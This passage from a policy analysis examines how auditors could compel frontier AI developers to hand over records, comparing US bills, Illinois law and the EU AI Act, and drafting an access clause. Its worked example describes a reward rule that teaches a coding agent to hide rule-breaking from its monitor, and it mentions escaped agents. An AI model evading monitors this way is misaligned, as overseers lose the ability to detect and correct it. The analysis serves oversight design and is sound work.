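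Under the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, an IVO that is refused access "may" refer the refusal to the Attorney General and to any state attorneys general who have signed up for referrals. Otherwise, the IVO only has to include the refusal in its next report to the Under Secretary, and only if it materially limited the assessment. The IVO must make a referral only if it decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and it must then inform the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

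The Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction and a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Each day of a continuing violation counts as a new one. The bill does not specify how to count several refusals, so a developer that withholds five logs might owe up to $1 million or up to $5 million a day. The injunction may be the stronger remedy, because a court can keep raising the fines for disobeying it.

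A participating state attorney general can bring the same kind of case, which gives the auditor a second chance if the federal Attorney General does not sue. But if the federal Attorney General later sues over the same violations, the state's case must pause, and it can resume only if the federal case ends without a binding decision on the merits. A federal Attorney General who was friendly to the developer could therefore halt a strong state case by suing, then settle for very little.

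A developer faces no daily penalty under section 5 for failing to keep assessment reports and supporting materials, or for refusing to show them to the Under Secretary or the Attorney General on request. An IVO that breaks either duty can lose its licence, but a developer faces only an injunction unless it has also broken a duty that carries the penalty. The lack of a penalty for refusing to show these materials matters less for the reports, which the IVO itself sends to the Under Secretary, than for the underlying logs, which may exist only on the developer's machines.

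The bill gives the Under Secretary, the official in charge of catastrophic AI risk, no subpoena power. In 1978 Staats attached to his testimony a list of more than 50 federal departments and agencies that could issue subpoenas, including the Department of Agriculture for its work on potato research and promotion. Without that power, the Under Secretary would have to rely on the developer's reports, the IVO's reports and the Attorney General's willingness to sue.

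Section 8 of the bill would give the Secretary of Commerce a much stronger power to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

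Refusing an auditor is not a ground for such an order. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence of the danger, and that evidence might be in the logs the developer is withholding. Congress could let the Secretary count an unexplained refusal as part of the evidence. A refusal alone should not be enough, because a company can have an honest dispute with its auditor about a harmless model.

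State penalties are smaller. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. New York's can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither law gives an outside auditor an enforceable right. Illinois requires an audit, but only its Attorney General can enforce the act, and that office receives the reports with the developer's redactions. The Attorney General may therefore never learn of a refusal that the auditor leaves out or the developer redacts.

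### What the European Commission can demand

Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over its technical documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers. The Commission could use its enforcement powers over these developers from 2 August 2026, and it made its first information requests that month.

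Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself, either because the information it has gathered is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. It can use an API or other technical means, including access to source code, and can appoint independent experts. Neither article mentions entering a developer's premises or interviewing its staff, so the Commission has less power than an American IVO would have to find out how people actually worked.

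Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently ignores a request, gives misleading answers or denies access to the model. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can both request the information and impose the fine, but it must give the developer a hearing first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. An American attorney general, by contrast, has to persuade a judge before the developer owes anything.

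### The price of a 30-day refusal

Suppose a developer with a yearly turnover of $50 billion refuses an IVO one log for 30 days. Under the FRONTIER Act it would owe at most

30 days × $1 million = $30 million

which is 0.06 percent of its turnover. The European maximum for refusing the Commission would be

3% × $50 billion = $1.5 billion

or 50 times as much. At the American rate, the developer could go on refusing for 1,500 days, just over four years, before it owed the same amount. It earns about $137 million a day, so each day's penalty equals roughly ten minutes of revenue. If the log would delay a product that earns $100 million a month, the company could treat the penalty as a business expense.

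For smaller companies the comparison can go the other way, because the American penalty takes no account of size.

| Yearly turnover | American maximum for 30 days | European maximum |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $30 million | €15 million |
| $1 billion | $30 million | $30 million |
| $50 billion | $30 million | $1.5 billion |

The European figures are maximums. The Commission must consider how serious the refusal was and how long it lasted, and would be unlikely to impose the full 3 percent for a month's delay in handing over one log. A single fine also creates less pressure to comply quickly than a daily fine.

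The Digital Services Act, another European law, combines the two approaches by letting the Commission charge the largest online platforms up to 5 percent of their average daily turnover for each day they fail to supply required information. For the developer in the example, that would be about $6.8 million a day, or $205 million for 30 days. A percentage rate would suit the FRONTIER Act better than a flat $1 million, since its very large developers can be a hundred times richer than the smallest companies it covers. The total would grow quickly, which would strengthen the case for suspending penalties while a neutral official reviews a good-faith objection.

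### How American inspectors got into Chinese audit files

A company can fear losing a market more than it fears a fine. Since 2003 an American regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, has inspected the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. For more than a decade, the Chinese authorities prevented it from fully inspecting firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. The board could not fine the Chinese government, and the audit firms could not open their files without the authorities' permission.

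In December 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. If a foreign government's position prevented the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board from inspecting a company's auditor for three years in a row, the company's shares could no longer trade in the United States. Well over a hundred Chinese companies were at risk. Congress was also considering a bill to shorten the period to two years.

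China signed an inspection agreement with the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in August 2022. The agreement let the board choose which firms and audits to examine, see complete, unredacted files, and interview staff. More than 30 inspectors worked in Hong Kong from September to November, and in December the board announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time. In May 2023, it reported serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it had examined at the first two firms.

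Years of negotiation had failed before the act, and access came about 20 months after it. This timing suggests that the threat produced the agreement but does not prove it, since China also had other reasons to reassure foreign investors. The inspection results also show why the inspectors wanted to see the papers. But the threat did harm too. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies announced they would leave the New York exchange, and investors in the other companies had spent two years unsure whether they could keep trading their shares.

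A similar rule for AI could make admitting an auditor a condition of the registration that the FRONTIER Act requires of large developers. The bill's penalty for operating without registration is only $10,000 a day, so Congress would have to add a stronger sanction. Shutting down a model that hospitals and banks already use would hurt many people who had done nothing wrong. Barring the developer from releasing new models until it admits the auditor would mostly harm the developer itself and, like the delisting threat, would give it time to change its mind.

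### Records that no longer exist

A developer can also delete a damaging log, which under the FRONTIER Act could be cheaper than refusing access. A developer that withholds the log from the IVO risks $1 million a day, but it may owe nothing if it deleted the log on a routine schedule before anyone asked for it.

Criminal law deters the worst cases. Under a federal statute passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, anyone who destroys records to obstruct a federal agency's investigation or official business faces up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that intent, which they can seldom do if software deleted the log on its usual 30-day schedule. They must also connect the audit to a federal agency. That connection is fairly clear for an IVO's assessment, which goes to the Under Secretary, but weaker for a compliance audit by a private firm that the developer hired.

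In a civil lawsuit, a court can sometimes tell the jury to assume that a lost record was bad for the party that lost it, which lawyers call an adverse inference. Since 2015, the federal rules have allowed this for electronic records only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence. The duty to preserve records for a lawsuit also begins only when the party should expect one. If a hospital sues in September over an attack in March, and the developer deleted its logs in April with no reason to expect a claim, the court probably won't give the jury that instruction. The committee that drafted the rule added that breaking a separate record-keeping law does not by itself prove that the party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve records for the lawsuit.

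An audit statute could set a simpler rule. If a framework promises that staff will review every alert within a day, and the developer cannot produce the records it was required to keep, the auditor would report that the promise was not met. The developer could rebut this with other evidence, such as staff messages sent at the time. The rule would sometimes be harsh on a company that lost its data by accident, but only the company controls its backups, and the consequence would be an unfavourable finding rather than a conviction.

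### Lawyers' files

Developers may also refuse access by citing legal privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and their clients. Cooley warns that audit reports under the Illinois act may guide regulators and become evidence in lawsuits, and advises companies to review the role of privilege before the audits begin. A developer could have its lawyers lead every incident investigation and then decline to show the auditor the lawyers' conclusions.

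Legal privilege covers what people tell their lawyers, but not the underlying facts. An engineer's memo to the company's lawyer about an escaped AI agent may be privileged, but the session log it describes is not. An auditor who has the log usually doesn't need the memo, but will have more difficulty if staff wrote down their explanation of the incident only for the lawyers.

The developer may also have an honest reason to refuse. American courts generally hold that a company gives up attorney-client privilege if it shows legal advice to an outside auditor, so people suing the company could then demand the same document. Congress lets banks give privileged papers to their regulators without losing the privilege against anyone else. If an AI statute did the same for auditors, developers could no longer cite that risk to withhold their lawyers' findings.

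### Employees who know what is missing

Penalties for refusing access don't apply to a record the auditor has never heard of, because she can't ask for it and so nobody refuses. For example, a developer might give her the official incident list while a second list, of escapes that managers decided not to count, sits on a team's private drive. An employee who knows about the second list can tell her it exists.

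The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public, including a developer's employee, confidentially report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary. She would have to review reports from developers, but reviewing those from the public would be optional. Because the channel is for critical safety incidents, it might not cover a report that managers had hidden records from an auditor. The bill would not protect the employee from dismissal, and an employee outside Illinois and California might not be able to rely on those states' whistleblower laws.

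Confidential reporting also works badly when few people knew the secret. If four engineers had access to the second list, their manager can guess who talked. Protection from retaliation then matters more than anonymity, and money may matter too. When a person's information leads to a large penalty, the Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10 to 30 percent of what the government collects. On the $30 million penalty in the earlier example, that would be $3 million to $9 million. An engineer whose shares in the company are worth more than that might still stay quiet, but the reward would at least make up for losing a job.

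## A draft access clause, tested on an example

Neither the Illinois act nor the FRONTIER Act provides a quick way to settle whether an auditor may see a particular record. The clause below would add one to a federal statute. It is an illustration that no legislature, agency or campaign group has proposed. In it, "auditor" covers both compliance auditors and IVOs, and "the agency" means the body in charge of the statute.

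### Records, retention and access

> (a) A frontier developer shall make and keep records of how it trains, tests, uses and releases each frontier model, including the reward settings, and of every incident involving the model.

The clause names reward settings, the scoring rules used in reinforcement learning, because a developer might regard them as code rather than records. Congress could instead leave the whole list to an agency, as it did for legal aid. The U.S. Code authorises the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal help for people who cannot afford it, to prescribe the records that recipients keep about its money. The corporation can easily change its list, but the provision requires no records until the corporation prescribes them.

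> (b) The developer shall keep incident records for five years and other records for 18 months. It shall not delete a record that an auditor has requested until any dispute about it ends. Rules may set shorter periods for customers' conversations.

Without the ban on deleting requested records, a developer could dispute a request until the log was due for deletion, then delete it. The clause could instead let the auditor extend the retention period. GAO can do this with the Legal Services Corporation's own accounts, which the corporation must otherwise keep for three years. But a cautious auditor of an AI developer might extend the period for every record, and the growing archive would become a better target for thieves.

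> (c) The auditor may inspect any record, system or model, and interview any employee, if she states in writing why a named part of the audit requires it. The developer shall comply unless it shows that her reason is wrong. This duty covers records held by an affiliate, contractor or cloud provider if the developer controls or can obtain them.

Brundage and colleagues would make access proportional to the audit's scope and intended level of assurance, so a company would not have to open everything for a modest audit. But the assurance levels are new, and a developer could call almost any awkward request disproportionate.

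### Deadlines and security terms

> (d) Within seven days of a request, the developer shall provide what the auditor asked for, or identify each part it withholds and give its reason. The auditor may agree to a longer period.

British company law sets no fixed deadline for answering an auditor. Under the Companies Act 2006, people who must give information to a company's auditor commit an offence if they fail to do so "without delay", unless providing it was not reasonably practicable. That wording suits both a one-page memo and a huge archive. But nobody can tell on which day a late answer becomes an offence, and prosecution is too drastic a response to a routine dispute over a log.

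> (e) The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive records on its premises and keep them confidential. It may not stop her from taking notes, searching the records with software, or leaving sealed working papers there.

The government could write one set of security terms for every audit, which would save weeks of negotiation. But terms strict enough for the results of weapons tests would needlessly slow down an auditor reading board minutes.

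### A referee for disputes

> (f) Either side may refer the dispute to a referee within three days of a refusal. The Secretary of Commerce shall appoint a panel of referees for fixed terms, and none may have a financial tie to a developer or auditor. The referee may read the record in private and shall decide within 14 days. The Secretary may reverse the decision within five more days, with published reasons. The decision then binds both sides unless a court changes it.

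British construction law has a similar procedure. Since 1998, either party to most building contracts has been able to take a dispute to an adjudicator, who normally decides within 28 days. Both parties must obey the decision until a court or arbitrator settles the matter for good. Parliament wanted to keep builders from going bankrupt while they waited for a judgment. Delay is also a problem in an AI audit, because the developer may replace the model before a court rules.

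Brundage and colleagues recommend escalation procedures and independent mediation for disputes over an audit's scope or burden. A mediator might find a compromise that neither side had considered, but cannot order either side to do anything, so a developer that gains from delay could attend every meeting and concede nothing.

An agency official could also decide these disputes. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives does this for emergency orders, giving a developer ten days to request a hearing and the Secretary 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary may delegate the hearing to a department officer. This would cost less than a separate panel, but the department that licenses IVOs would also judge their disputes.

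The panel could not be fully independent either. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a senior official appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate must be able to review the final decisions of the government's patent judges. The same rule would probably apply to referees, so the clause lets the Secretary reverse them. A Secretary could use this power to help a favoured company, though the published reasons would at least make the interference visible.

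The panel could be small. If ten developers each had 12 disputes a year and each dispute took a referee four working days, the total would be 480 working days a year, which about two full-time referees could cover.

### Refusals, courts, secrets and rules

> (g) The auditor shall list in her report every request that the developer refused or answered late, and state how each dispute ended. If the developer disobeys a referee's decision, the auditor shall tell the agency within seven days.

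The FRONTIER Act would have IVOs describe only "material" limits on their access. This shortens the report, but it lets an auditor who wants to keep her client decide which limits are material. If the report listed every limit, readers would have to sort the serious refusals from the trivial ones.

> (h) If the developer disobeys a referee's decision, the agency may ask a federal district court to order access. The court shall set a timetable within ten days. Daily penalties start when the decision takes effect.

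The bill already gives a court ten days to schedule a challenge to an emergency order. This clause delays penalties so that the developer can get a neutral decision before it risks any money.

Congress could let the auditor sue, using the False Claims Act as a model. Under that act, a private person can sue over fraud against the government and keep part of the proceeds. The Supreme Court has held that this share gives the person standing. Auditors would no longer depend on officials to act, but an auditor who earns money when a developer refuses access would have a reason to provoke refusals.

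> (i) Anyone who receives a record under this clause shall keep it confidential, except as the audit report or a court case requires. The developer shall show the auditor any factual findings in its lawyers' files, and does not lose legal privilege by doing so.

The law on the Legal Services Corporation instead bars both the corporation and GAO from seeing anything under attorney-client privilege. That makes sense for legal aid offices, whose files contain many of their clients' secrets. The same exclusion would give an AI developer a reason to have lawyers run every incident investigation. But subsection (i) has a drawback too, because engineers may be less frank with the company's lawyers if an auditor will read what they said.

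> (j) The agency may by rule specify what each record must contain, require additional records and lengthen retention periods. It shall invite public comment and publish each rule 30 days before the rule takes effect. It may repeal its own additions but may not reduce the duties in this clause.

If the agency could also reduce the statutory duties, it could quickly drop a requirement that had become useless. But developers could then lobby officials for cuts they could not get from Congress.

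### The dispute day by day

Suppose a developer uses a coding model only inside the company. In its framework, the developer promises never to train a model to avoid its monitors and to have staff review every monitoring alert within a day. In June 2029 the auditor asks for the model's reward settings and its incident logs for January to March. She explains that she will use the settings to check whether training taught the model to avoid alerts, and the logs to check how quickly staff reviewed the alerts.

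| Date | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June | 0 | The auditor makes her request |
| 11 June | 7 | The developer refuses and offers a two-page summary |
| 13 June | 9 | The auditor refers the dispute to a referee |
| 18 June | 14 | The referee reads the settings at the developer's office and hears both sides |
| 27 June | 23 | The referee decides |
| 2 July | 28 | The Secretary's time to reverse the decision runs out |
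| 3 July | 29 | The auditor starts reading |
| 10 July | 36 | The cloud provider supplies its backups |

The developer argues that the records are irrelevant because no customer has ever used the model. The referee rejects this argument because the framework's promises cover every frontier model.

The secrecy argument partly succeeds. Most of the 400 scoring rules in the settings train the model to write better code. Those rules are irrelevant to the audit but would be valuable to a competitor. The referee therefore lets the auditor read only the 30 rules that mention alerts, monitors or permissions, plus 20 chosen at random from the other 370. The random sample guards against misleading labels. If 37 of those 370 rules secretly affected monitoring, the sample would miss all of them only about 11 percent of the time. The auditor must read the rules at the developer's office and may not copy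 them.

The developer also says it no longer has the logs for 12 days in February, because an engineer changed a storage setting. It should have kept them until February 2034. The referee orders it to hand over the logs for the other 78 days at once and to ask its cloud provider for backups. The provider still has the logs for five of the missing days. The agency's rules under subsection (j) require developers to send out daily fingerprints of their logs, so the auditor can check that nobody has altered the backups.

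One of the scoring rules gives an agent 10 points for completing a task and takes away 4 for each alert. Its effect depends on how the agent works:

| Agent's behaviour | Tasks completed | Tasks with an alert | Average score per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rules | 50% | 0% | 5.0 |
| Breaks the rules openly | 100% | 60% | 7.6 |
| Breaks the rules and hides from the monitor | 100% | 10% | 9.6 |

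Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores highest, so this rule teaches the model to hide its rule-breaking. If the developer raised the penalty to 10 points, breaking the rules openly would score only 4, but hiding it would still score 9. The two-page summary stated, accurately, that the company "penalises agents that set off alerts". That sounded prudent, and the problem was visible only in the rule itself.

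The auditor reports that the developer broke its promise about training, that staff reviewed alerts late on three of the 83 days with logs, and that the company cannot show it reviewed any alerts on the seven days without logs. The dispute delayed her work by about four weeks. The clause does not force the developer to change the scoring rule, so the statute would need a separate power to order corrections.

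If the developer had ignored the referee, daily penalties would have started on 3 July. If the agency had sued on 6 July, the court would have had to set a timetable by 16 July, but a ruling could easily have taken another month or two.

### Where the same dispute would stall

| Question | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, compliance auditor | FRONTIER Act, IVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| When must the developer answer? | No deadline | "Timely" | "Timely", on request |
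| Who decides whether the auditor may see the settings? | A court, if the state sues | A court, if the government sues | A court, if the government sues |
| Must the reviewer report the refusal? | Not expressly | Not expressly | Yes, if it is a material limit |
| Was deleting the February logs a violation? | No | No | Only if they supported an earlier report |

Under the act that the Illinois General Assembly passed, the auditor should win the argument about relevance, because the framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. But the dispute would probably stall on 11 June, when the developer refused access. The state's Attorney General would have to bring any case, and refusing access is not on the act's list of conduct that can lead to a penalty.

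The list does include failing to have an independent audit performed. The Attorney General could argue that an audit without the necessary records does not count, and the developer would answer that it hired an auditor and received a signed report. The state can also penalise a company for breaking its own framework, but the evidence of a breach is in the settings the developer is withholding.

An employee who works on safety incidents could end the deadlock by reporting the refusal to the state. The act's whistleblower protection would probably apply, because withholding necessary materials arguably violates the act, even though the act sets no penalty for doing so. The state's emergency management agency can hold hearings only about developers that fail to register or pay their fees.

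Under the FRONTIER Act, refusing a compliance auditor is a violation that can lead to daily penalties. But the bill has no procedure for the auditor to refer a refusal to the government, and her contract might forbid her from doing so, so the dispute would stall while she tried to get the government's attention. An IVO could refer the refusal to the Attorney General on 11 June, but the developer could withhold the settings until a judge ruled.

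The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment, but the developer might refuse the new reviewer too. She could also demand the materials that support an IVO's report, but these probably don't include settings that the IVO never saw. The simplest amendment would extend the hearing procedure for emergency orders to disputes about access. Saxena reports that Rep. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, named third-party auditing among the measures that both large developers and safety advocates support. Developers may support it less if they have to justify a refusal within a week.

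### Records that someone else holds

In the example, the developer could get the backups because its contract with the cloud provider entitled it to them. Without that term, subsection (c) would not have covered the backups, and the auditor would have had 12 missing days instead of seven. The statute could require developers to put such a term in every contract for computing, storage or data. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* tell auditors to review dataset licences and contracts with outside data suppliers. An auditor who did this at the start of her work would see which of them lacked access terms before she needed the records.

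Auditors could also go directly to the outside company. The law on the Legal Services Corporation entitles the corporation's auditors to check transactions with the banks and other custodians that hold its money. An AI developer's auditor could ask a cloud provider how many chips the developer used in February and for how long. The developer's staff could not edit the provider's bills, so the auditor could use them to check the developer's compute records. The provider would have to protect its other customers, so the right should cover only the developer's account.

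The FRONTIER Act extends an IVO's duties to its subcontractors but has no matching provision for a developer's contractors. Read literally, its definition of an affiliate also leaves out a subsidiary that the developer owns directly, because it covers only companies linked by control "through an intermediary". The Illinois definition covers both direct and indirect control. But neither text mentions affiliates in its access clause, so a developer could argue that a sister company need not open its files.

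A model bill on product liability from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of AI, defines developers more broadly. It includes companies linked to the developer by day-to-day managerial authority over the development, training, evaluation or release of models, and excludes passive investors and lenders. That definition would cover a foreign laboratory run by the same managers. But it might not cover a sister company that only stores logs, so subsection (c) depends on who can obtain the record rather than who manages the work.

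Foreign law can still block access. Under the British Companies Act, an auditor can require a parent company to get information from a foreign subsidiary, and the parent must take all reasonable steps to do so. Those steps may fail if the other country forbids exporting the records. The auditor could then travel there to read them. If the law forbids that too, she should treat the records as missing and report that the developer cannot show it kept the relevant promise. This is harsh on a company that chose the location for innocent reasons, but otherwise a developer could store the records of its worst incidents in whichever country had the strictest secrecy laws. Requiring a second copy in the United States would solve the problem in some cases, but in others keeping that copy would break the foreign law. A second copy would also increase the risk of theft.

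### Small developers, open weights and abusive auditors

The seven-day deadline would be hardest on small companies. If a developer with 40 employees received 30 requests and each took six hours to answer, the work would take one person 180 hours, or more than a month. The statute could give small developers three weeks to answer. Their audits would then take longer, even though a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's.

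The clause also works poorly for open-weight models. A draft statute by Dean W. Ball distinguishes open-weights release, in which anyone can download the model's parameters, from hosted inference, in which the developer runs the model and customers use it remotely. A developer that hosts its model can log what the model does. If a hospital downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers, any incident logs belong to the hospital, which is not a frontier developer and has no duty to keep them. Congress could extend the duty to everyone who runs such a model, but that would burden thousands of ordinary organisations. An auditor can at least examine the weights without the developer's permission, and subsection (a) still covers the developer's records of how it trained and tested the model.

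An auditor could also abuse the right of access. Goyal and colleagues point out that even API access is enough to extract training data or distil a model, which means training a copy on its answers. An auditor could send a model a million questions and sell the answers to a competitor. The developer should therefore log every query she sends and every file she opens, and be able to ask the referee to limit the number of queries. The nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose could revoke the accreditation of an auditor who misused her access.

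Excessive requests are harder to deal with because an auditor can make them in good faith. The referee could order an auditor to pay the developer's costs when a request had no plausible purpose. But a penalty for every failed request would also discourage justified ones, because a small audit firm often cannot afford to lose a dispute that a developer worth billions can.
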